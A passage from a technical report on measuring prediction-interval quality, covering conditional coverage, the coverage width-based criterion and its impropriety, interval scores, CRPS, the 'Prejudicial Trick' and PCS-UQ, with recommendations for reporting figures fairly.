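The calculated true average gap for the constant intervals is about 0.093, so L₁-ERT detected nearly all of it. The clusters mixed cases with high and low noise, so they barely distinguished the two sets of intervals. The search for the worst slice wrongly flagged the perfect intervals, because an eight-dimensional space always contains some slice where misses happen to be common.

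Real data were harder. On four large datasets with constant-width intervals, Braun and colleagues compared each classifier's L₁-ERT with the highest value any of them reached on that dataset. The best classifier averaged 72% of that value over all test sizes, and LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 68%. Grouping the inputs into clusters averaged only 38% and was near zero on two of the four datasets. The researchers recommend LightGBM as the default.

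An ERT near zero is weaker evidence than a high one. Coverage may be even, but the classifier may also have been poor, the test set may have been small, or the analyst may have left out the input that matters. If the weather service's data did not include the town, a classifier could have found the problem only if other inputs revealed it.

### Grouping by the true outcome

Some studies group cases by the true outcome instead of by something known before the prediction. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* does this for six rates of processes that form or remove rain in clouds. With a 90% target, overall PICP across the six rates ranged from 87.6% to 92.0% for split conformal prediction and from 86.4% to 90.6% for CQR.

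With neural networks predicting the rate of autoconversion, in which cloud droplets merge into raindrops, split conformal prediction covered 89.98% of the true rates and CQR covered 89.77%. But split conformal prediction covered almost 100% of true rates smaller than Q, the fixed half-width of its intervals, and far fewer than 90% of the larger ones, while CQR covered about 90% of rates of every size.

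The rates span several orders of magnitude, and errors on tiny rates are usually tiny too, so nearly all of those errors are smaller than Q. The intervals covered 90% of cases overall, but the misses fell on the largest rates. The researchers therefore prefer CQR when large values matter most.

But grouping by the true outcome can make perfect intervals look bad. Suppose predicted temperatures vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the actual temperature varies around each prediction with the same standard deviation. If both are Gaussian, an interval of ±4.9 °C covers 90% of days, whatever the prediction, but it covers 98% of the days that turn out exactly average and only 63% of those that turn out 8.5 °C warmer than average. On very warm days, the forecast was usually warm but still too low, so selecting those days selects large errors. This is why the measure grouped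 by true outcome wrongly indicated a problem with the perfect intervals of Braun and colleagues.

The forecaster could not have prevented these misses by widening the intervals for very warm days, since nobody knows in advance which days those will be. Someone deciding how far to trust a new forecast can use coverage grouped by predicted temperature, while a planner checking how often past intervals included the heatwaves that occurred needs coverage grouped by actual temperature. Doctors make a similar distinction between the share of sick people whom a test detects and the share of positive results that are correct.

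In the cloud data, this kind of selection probably explains little of split conformal prediction's failure, because CQR had nearly equal coverage across the same groups. Grouping by the predicted rate as well would test this directly.

### What average coverage says about one forecast

Even within small groups, coverage is a frequency over many cases, while a user often has only one. Recht gives the example of a forecast that a country's economy has a 95% probability of growing by between 0 and 7% in a certain quarter, which happens only once. The 95% depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and it is unclear what a policymaker should do differently because of it. Recht would rather have forecasters explain what to do if the forecast turns out wrong.

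Recht made a more specific argument against conformal prediction in 2024, which Jessica Hullman summarises in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). Recht argues that users want coverage for the case in front of them, which a guarantee about the average does not provide. The guarantee is about how often the algorithm is right, but people read it as the probability that this prediction is right.

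Sluijterman and colleagues describe another problem with testing on a single dataset. Suppose the true relation is a straight line through the origin, and a method gives a perfect 95% confidence interval for its slope. If the interval contains the true slope, the resulting band contains the true line at every input. Otherwise, it misses the line everywhere except at the origin. Coverage of the line on any one test set is therefore practically 0% or 100%, rather than 95%. Noise hides this effect in prediction intervals, but errors in the fitted model still affect many test cases together. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend simulations with a known true function, where a researcher can repeatedly draw new data and measure coverage at each input. However, a good result on simulated data may not carry over to the real problem.

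Defenders of conformal prediction often cite its long-run coverage. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* quotes the argument that successive predictions will be right at the stated rate if cases are independent draws from one distribution. This argument is sound for the weather service, which issues forecasts for both towns every day, but it does not help a farmer who lives inland, where long-run coverage is 44%.

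Another reply treats the nominal level as a forecast of whether the interval will be right. Scott Lee (2026) argues for this reading of confidence intervals in *Confidence as Forecast*, treating coverage as a random event and the nominal level as its probability. The statistician Jerzy Neyman, by contrast, held that the probability that a calculated interval contains the parameter is either 0 or 1.

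The same idea works for prediction intervals, but then a better-informed forecast should replace a worse one. Someone who knows only the overall figure can reasonably put the chance of coverage at 68%, and the average squared error of this forecast is 0.217. Someone who knows the town would say 92% or 44%, which reduces the error to 0.159. For an inland forecast, 68% is therefore a poor answer once the user knows the town and its record.

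In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian (2024) doubts that users always want a probability that uses every available input. If the input is a photograph's pixels and the outcome is the name of the object in it, there may be nothing random left once the input is fixed. Coverage for that exact input is then either 0% or 100%. A probability such as 90% makes sense only for a group of similar photographs, and someone has to decide which photographs count as similar.

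The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but Vovk's bound applies to the particular set in use, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs of results of this kind. These results still average coverage over patients or days.

Hullman accepts most of Recht's criticisms but thinks the value of an interval depends on the decision and on what the user would have without it. For example, a doctor shown several possible diagnoses by an image model may consider one they would have missed if shown only one. In a comment under the post, researchers report a preregistered randomised trial in which people did tasks more accurately with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee, so the benefit presumably came from letting the size vary with the difficulty of the case, and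 the trial is stronger evidence for using adaptive sets than for the value of the guarantee.

Recht also argued that point predictions are nearly enough if people can correct their mistakes later. Andrew Gelman replied in another comment that this cannot be true in general, particularly for one large decision with little chance to adapt. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the two-party vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, the point prediction is a defeat, but with Gaussian errors the candidate has a 37% chance of winning.

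One of Recht's objections still holds despite these replies, because decisions can change the outcomes that the intervals predict. If a doctor treats every patient whose upper bound is above 140 mmHg, the treatment will lower many of those patients' blood pressures below what the model predicted, and some readings will fall below their intervals. A PICP calculated from these patients' readings will then partly measure the effect of the treatment.

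## Interval width and scores that combine it with coverage

Intervals can have exactly the right coverage and still contain no information. Suppose that for each patient, a program randomly returns either the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity, with probability 68.27%, or the empty set. The infinite interval always contains the reading and the empty set never does, so the expected coverage ratio at one sigma is 1. The probabilities are the same for every patient, so the expected ratio is also 1 for patients over 65 and for any other group. Even perfect conditional coverage does not make intervals useful, so a comparison of methods also has to consider width.

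### Mean width and its normalised form

The mean prediction interval width (MPIW) is the average distance between the bounds:

MPIW = (1/N) × Σ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

The interval widths for the ten blood pressure patients in this report's first table range from 16 to 22 mmHg, with a mean of 19.0 mmHg. Many authors divide the mean width by R, the range of the outcomes, to compare outcomes with different units. The result is the normalised mean width (NMPIW). The ten readings range from 106 to 178 mmHg, so R is 72 mmHg and the NMPIW is 19.0/72, or 0.26.

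The range depends on only the two most extreme readings. Without the patient whose reading was 178, R drops to 38 and the normalised width rises to 0.49, although the other nine intervals do not change. The range also tends to grow with the size of the test set. For Gaussian outcomes, it averages about 5.0 standard deviations with 100 cases and 7.7 with 10,000. Normalised widths are therefore comparable only on the same test set, and dividing by the standard deviation of the outcomes would be more stable.

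Widths are also comparable only at similar coverage. With Gaussian errors, an interval that covers 85% is 12% narrower than one that covers 90%, so an overconfident method can look more precise than a correct one. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) therefore judged methods by both coverage and average width. They followed the high-quality principle, a term Pearce and colleagues had used for reaching the target coverage with the smallest average width.

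### The coverage width-based criterion

Two separate numbers don't always produce a ranking, because one method may have better coverage and another narrower intervals. Khosravi and colleagues combined the two in 2011 in the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), where lower is better. If PICP is at or above the target p, the CWC is just the normalised width. Below the target, it is

CWC = NMPIW × [1 + exp(η(p − PICP))]

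They proposed η = 50, which makes the penalty steep. With a 90% target, a PICP of 0.85 multiplies the width by 13, and the ten patients' PICP of 0.80 multiplies it by 149.

The criterion also jumps at the target. It equals the width at a PICP of 0.900, but 2.05 times the width at 0.899. In a test set of 1,000 cases, correct 90% intervals have a PICP below 0.9 nearly half the time, so chance alone often doubles the score. Dewolf and colleagues describe a version for training networks that removes the jump by multiplying the width by 2 at or above the target and by gradually more below it. They note that the formula makes intuitive sense but has no theoretical derivation.

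Pinson and Tastu (2014) made a more serious criticism in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, where they showed that the criterion is not proper. A score is proper if, on average, no forecast can do better than the true one. With an improper score, a forecaster can get a better result without making a better forecast.

Their counterexample has outcomes between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so most outcomes lie near either end. The true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.017 and 0.983. The interval between them covers 90% of outcomes and has a width of 0.966. Its CWC is also 0.966 because the outcomes have a range of 1. A second forecaster gives the full interval from 0 to 1 at random 90% of the time and the single value 0.5 otherwise. Coverage is again 90%, but the average width is only 0.9, so the random intervals have a lower, and therefore better,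 CWC.

An even simpler way to exploit the formula is to give the point prediction as both bounds. The width is then zero, and because the formula multiplies the width by the penalty, the CWC is also zero. This is the best possible score, even though the intervals may not contain any of the outcomes.

Khosravi and co-authors had used the criterion both to tune their intervals and to compare methods in several papers on wind power and electricity demand. Pinson and Tastu concluded that this made the quality of the results hard to judge. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in a short note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation”*, which analysed how the criterion had affected their results and discussed alternatives.

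Pearce and colleagues later changed the training version to average the width only over intervals that contain the outcome. The random forecaster above no longer scores well, because its intervals that contain the outcome all have a width of 1. Dewolf and colleagues still class the new version as a heuristic without performance guarantees.

### The interval score

Pinson and Tastu recommended scores based on a 1972 proposal by Winkler. The usual form is the interval score. For a target of 1 − α, each case scores

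width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval

The distance is zero for a covered outcome, and lower scores are better. For the ten patients, α is 0.1, so each mmHg outside the interval adds 20 to the score. The two misses, of 1 and 18 mmHg, add 380 in total, or 38 per patient. Adding the mean width of 19 mmHg gives an average score of 57 mmHg. The larger miss contributes 36 of the 57, although PICP counts both misses equally.

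The interval score equals the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. The expected pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile, so no bounds have a better expected interval score than the true quantiles. The score is therefore proper.

In Pinson and Tastu's example, the true quantiles have an expected interval score of 0.98, and the random intervals have one of 1.65. The random intervals are somewhat narrower on average, but they receive large penalties when the forecaster gives 0.5 and the outcome is near 0 or 1.

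The score can also be better for a method whose coverage ratio is further from 1. In the weather example, the forecast errors have standard deviations of 1 °C in the coastal town and 3 °C in the inland town. The table compares three sets of one-sigma intervals for these towns.

| Intervals | Coverage ratio | Mean width (°C) | Interval score (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.76 °C in both towns | 1.00 | 3.5 | 6.88 |
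| ±0.9 °C on the coast, ±2.7 °C inland | 0.93 | 3.6 | 6.13 |
| ±1 °C on the coast, ±3 °C inland (the true quantiles) | 1.00 | 4.0 | 6.10 |

The first set has exactly the right coverage and the smallest mean width, but it has the worst interval score because its intervals are too wide on the coast and miss 56% of inland temperatures, often by several degrees. The second set's intervals are 10% too narrow everywhere, but their widths are correct relative to one another.

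The intervals from the true quantiles are the widest of the three. Ranking by mean width at equal coverage would therefore place the constant intervals above the correct ones, even if no one tried to exploit the measure. Pearce and colleagues' change, which counts only the intervals that contain the outcome, does not fix this, because the mean widths are still 3.5 °C for the constant intervals and 4.0 °C for the correct ones.

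In the table, making the correct intervals 10% narrower raises the interval score by only 0.5% but lowers the coverage ratio by 7%. The score is good for comparing whole methods but poor at detecting small errors in width, so it cannot replace PICP.

### CRPS and the conversion of intervals into Gaussians

The interval score evaluates two quantiles, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates a whole predicted distribution. Let F(v) be the predicted probability of an outcome at or below v, and let H(v) be 0 for v below the observed value and 1 from there on. Then

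CRPS = ∫ (F(v) − H(v))² dv

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in the units of the outcome, and lower is better. If the model predicts a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it is proper for the same reason as the interval score.

For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral becomes

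σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

If a model predicts 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 10, a reading of 120 scores 2.3 mmHg and a reading of 130 scores 6.0. (The preprint by Wibbeke and colleagues prints this formula with the opposite sign, which would make worse predictions score lower.)

A bare interval has no F, so Bench and colleagues convert it into a Gaussian. For an interval meant to reach k standard deviations on either side,

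μ = (L + U)/2 and σ = (U − L)/(2k)

The conversion assumes that the midpoint is both the mean and the median, that the distribution is symmetric, and that its tails are Gaussian. A quantile or conformal method makes none of these assumptions and gives only two bounds and a probability of coverage between them. If the true distribution has another shape, the CRPS penalises the method for assumptions the analyst made.

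The clinic waiting times from earlier in this report, which follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, show how large the penalty can be. Suppose a method predicts both pairs of quantiles perfectly.

| Forecast | Mean (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) | Expected CRPS (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian from the exact one-sigma interval | 10.1 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
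| Gaussian from the exact two-sigma interval | 19.0 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The two-sigma interval runs from 0.2 to 37.8 minutes, so the conversion gives an average wait of 19 minutes, the midpoint, which is almost twice the true average. Both bounds are exactly right, but the CRPS is two thirds higher than it should be.

The effect is much smaller for blood pressure, where errors are closer to symmetric. For resnet on new patients, quantile regression has a systolic CRPS of 8.91 mmHg when Bench and colleagues convert the one-sigma interval to a Gaussian, and 9.12 mmHg when they convert the two-sigma interval. The average error also rises, from 12.59 to 12.93 mmHg, because they use the interval's midpoint as the prediction instead of the median. The network predicts all its quantiles together, so the conversion probably explains the 0.21 mmHg difference in CRPS. On the same data, the best and worst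 of the methods that output a Gaussian directly differ by only 0.14 mmHg.

An analyst can avoid the conversion by averaging the pinball loss over the quantiles the method predicts and comparing it with the same average for the Gaussian methods at the same levels. With a single interval, this amounts to comparing interval scores. Even when no conversion is needed, CRPS mostly reflects accuracy, which is why Monte Carlo dropout could have the best CRPS in the blood pressure study with a one-sigma coverage ratio of 1.085.

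### How average length can fall while coverage holds

Researchers in conformal prediction usually report coverage and average length separately, not as a combined score. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, showed that a useless change can improve this pair of numbers too. Their Prejudicial Trick, a more general form of Pinson and Tastu's random forecaster, gives randomly chosen cases an interval of zero length and all the others an interval with a higher coverage target.

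They illustrate it with two doctors who predict recovery times. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of the patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest, chosen at random, that they will recover immediately. Both doctors have 60% coverage (0.75 × 80% for Bob), but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4.

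The trick does not always work. Let W(u) be a method's average length at coverage u, and p the target. Giving intervals with a higher coverage u to a share p/u of the cases, and zero length to the rest, keeps overall coverage at p. The average length becomes (p/u) × W(u), which is below W(p) whenever

W(u)/u < W(p)/p

For the doctors, dividing interval length by coverage gives 5/0.8 = 6.25 years and 4/0.6 = 6.67 years. Widening the intervals lowers this ratio if an extra percentage point of coverage adds less length than the existing points do on average.

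With Gaussian errors centred on zero, each extra percentage point of coverage requires a larger increase in interval length than the last. Mixing longer intervals with zero-length ones therefore always increases the average length needed for a given overall coverage. Replacing 90% intervals with a mixture of 95% and zero-length intervals that still has 90% coverage would make them 13% longer on average.

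The result is different when predictions are biased. If a model always predicts about 20 units too low and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a symmetric interval must extend about 20 units in each direction before it covers many outcomes, and a little extra length then covers nearly all of them. The 90% interval is 42.6 units long and the 95% interval is 43.3, so the mixture averages 41.0 units, almost 4% shorter than the 90% interval.

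Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten datasets with split conformal prediction and a 90% target. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and the average interval length fell on nine of the ten, by up to 5%. On one of the nine, it fell only from 20.81 to 20.80, far less than the variation between runs.

The favourable condition in these experiments came from a bias of 5, 10 or 20, deliberately added to the labels to imitate a poorly specified model. The ordinary intervals were about 10, 21 and 42 units long, roughly twice the bias, so nearly all of their length came from the bias. Correcting the two ends of the interval separately would have removed most of this extra length and shortened the intervals far more than the trick did. The experiments confirm that a meaningless change can improve both numbers, but they are not evidence that published methods get their short intervals in a similar way.

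As a remedy, Min and colleagues propose reporting interval stability. This is the variance in an interval's length across repeated runs of the same method on the same case with the same calibration data, averaged over cases, and lower values are better. Ordinary split conformal prediction scores zero because it gives the same interval every time, while the trick scored between 0.58 and 1.26.

This measure cannot distinguish the trick from legitimate sources of randomness. For example, localised conformal prediction divides errors by an estimate of their local size, and that estimate changes when the model is retrained. The measure's values for this method ranged from 0.01 to 1.41, and on two of the ten datasets they were higher than the trick's. Knowing about such variation is still useful, because a researcher could retrain a method many times and report the run with the shortest intervals.

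Bob could also keep interval stability from detecting the trick by choosing the unlucky patients by the last digit of their record numbers instead of at random. Every run would then give the same intervals, so interval stability would be zero, and the average length would be just as short. A histogram of the lengths would reveal both versions of the trick, because a quarter of the intervals would have zero length. The interval score would also penalise both, provided the patients who get zero length recover no sooner than the others.

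### PCS-UQ and ranking by width

PCS-UQ is a recent method whose case rests partly on width at equal coverage. The name refers to predictability, computability and stability, three principles for data analysis. The method has four steps:

1. Train several candidate models and keep the one that predicts best on a validation set.
2. Refit that model on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.
3. For each case, collect the predictions of the models that did not train on it, and take their 5% and 95% quantiles as a first interval.
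4. Stretch all the intervals around their medians by one common factor, chosen so that they cover 90% of the outcomes.

The first intervals reflect only how much the refitted models' predictions differ, so the factor in the last step has to account for the noise in individual outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues compared PCS-UQ with three conformal methods on 17 datasets, dividing interval widths by the range of the test outcomes. PCS-UQ's intervals were on average 10% to 20% narrower than those from split conformal prediction and a version of it that scales errors by their estimated local size. They were 5% narrower than those from the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which also refits models on resampled data but widens every interval by the same amount.

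For each conformal method, they reported the underlying model with the smallest average width on the test sets, among those that reached the target. This favours the conformal methods, because a user could not make that choice in advance. But each conformal method had to use one model for all 17 datasets, while PCS-UQ could pick a different one for each, which favours PCS-UQ.

The advantage over the jackknife method is small enough for a difference in coverage to explain it. With Gaussian errors, an interval that covers 91.7% is 5% wider than one that meets the 90% target. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had first adjusted all the methods to the same coverage.

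Split conformal prediction trained on only half of the available cases, which also explains part of PCS-UQ's advantage over it. In a separate test, calibrating PCS-UQ on cases left out of the resampling, instead of using a fixed split, shortened its intervals by about 5%.

The two-town example shows that narrow intervals at equal coverage can be poorly distributed. PCS-UQ is less open to this objection than most methods because it also maintained its average coverage across subgroups. The version in the experiments has no formal coverage guarantee because it selects the model and calibrates the intervals on the same data, but Agarwal and colleagues proved a guarantee for a modified version with a separate calibration set.

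### Measures that disagree about the same predictions

The choice of measure can determine which method ranks best. Wibbeke and colleagues tested how closely 13 measures agree. They trained ensembles of five networks on 16 real datasets and ranked the datasets from best to worst by each measure.

The measures formed two main groups. One contained the interval score, CRPS and other proper scores, together with the size of the prediction errors and the average predicted uncertainty. The other contained measures that compare predictions with outcomes at several levels or in several bins, such as Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration score and the ENCE. Measures within each group mostly agreed well, but some rankings from different groups were partly reversed. PICP and the CWC did not fit clearly into either group.

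Some disagreement is expected because the groups measure different things. A dataset with very noisy outcomes has a poor CRPS even if every predicted distribution is correct, while its calibration score can be close to zero. Disagreement on the same data is more worrying. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to each real dataset, and in nearly every case at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could therefore make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

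To find out which measures were right, Wibbeke and colleagues generated predictions that they considered perfectly calibrated, distorted them on purpose, and counted a measure as detecting the damage if it worsened by at least 3%. The CWC and the ENCE were the most dependable. This result is compatible with Pinson and Tastu's, despite the apparent conflict, because they tested whether a forecaster can exploit a measure. A measure can react to ordinary errors, as Wibbeke and colleagues tested, and still be easy to exploit.

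The 3% threshold also favours the CWC. If Gaussian standard deviations are 10% too small, coverage at a 95% target falls to 92.2%, which makes the CWC about 4.5 times as large. The proper scores also get worse, as they should, but by less than 3%. The expected interval score rises by 2.2% and the CRPS by 0.3%.

In another test, the researchers multiplied all the predictions by 0.9, and several proper scores improved. The predictions may have become better, although the researchers regard the result as a flaw in the scores. They created each prediction by adding noise to the true outcome, so very high predictions were usually too high and very low ones too low. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the best forecast lies 80% of the way from the average outcome to the prediction, so shrinking the predictions can improve them.

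Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE overall and advise using at least 500 to 1,000 cases for any of these measures. But calculating the ENCE requires a standard deviation for every case, so for quantile regression and conformal prediction it depends on the same Gaussian conversion as the CRPS.

### Figures for a fair comparison

No single number is enough to compare methods that produce intervals. Each figure in the table guards against a particular failure.

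| Figure to report | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| PICP and the exact target | Intervals that cover 85% instead of 90% look 12% more precise |
| Mean width in the outcome's own units, beside the standard deviation of the outcomes | One extreme reading can halve the normalised width |
| Distribution of the widths, with the share that are zero or infinite | Bob's intervals are shorter on average than Alice's |
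| Interval score at the same target for every method | Constant intervals for the two towns beat the true quantiles on mean width |
| Coverage in groups that matter to users | The same constant intervals miss 56% of inland temperatures |
| Results from several training runs | A researcher can report only the run with the shortest intervals |
| CRPS only for methods that predict a distribution | Perfect two-sigma quantiles for the waiting times get a CRPS that is two thirds too high |

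Researchers should choose these figures before they see the results, since almost any recalibration in Wibbeke and colleagues' tests improved at least one measure.
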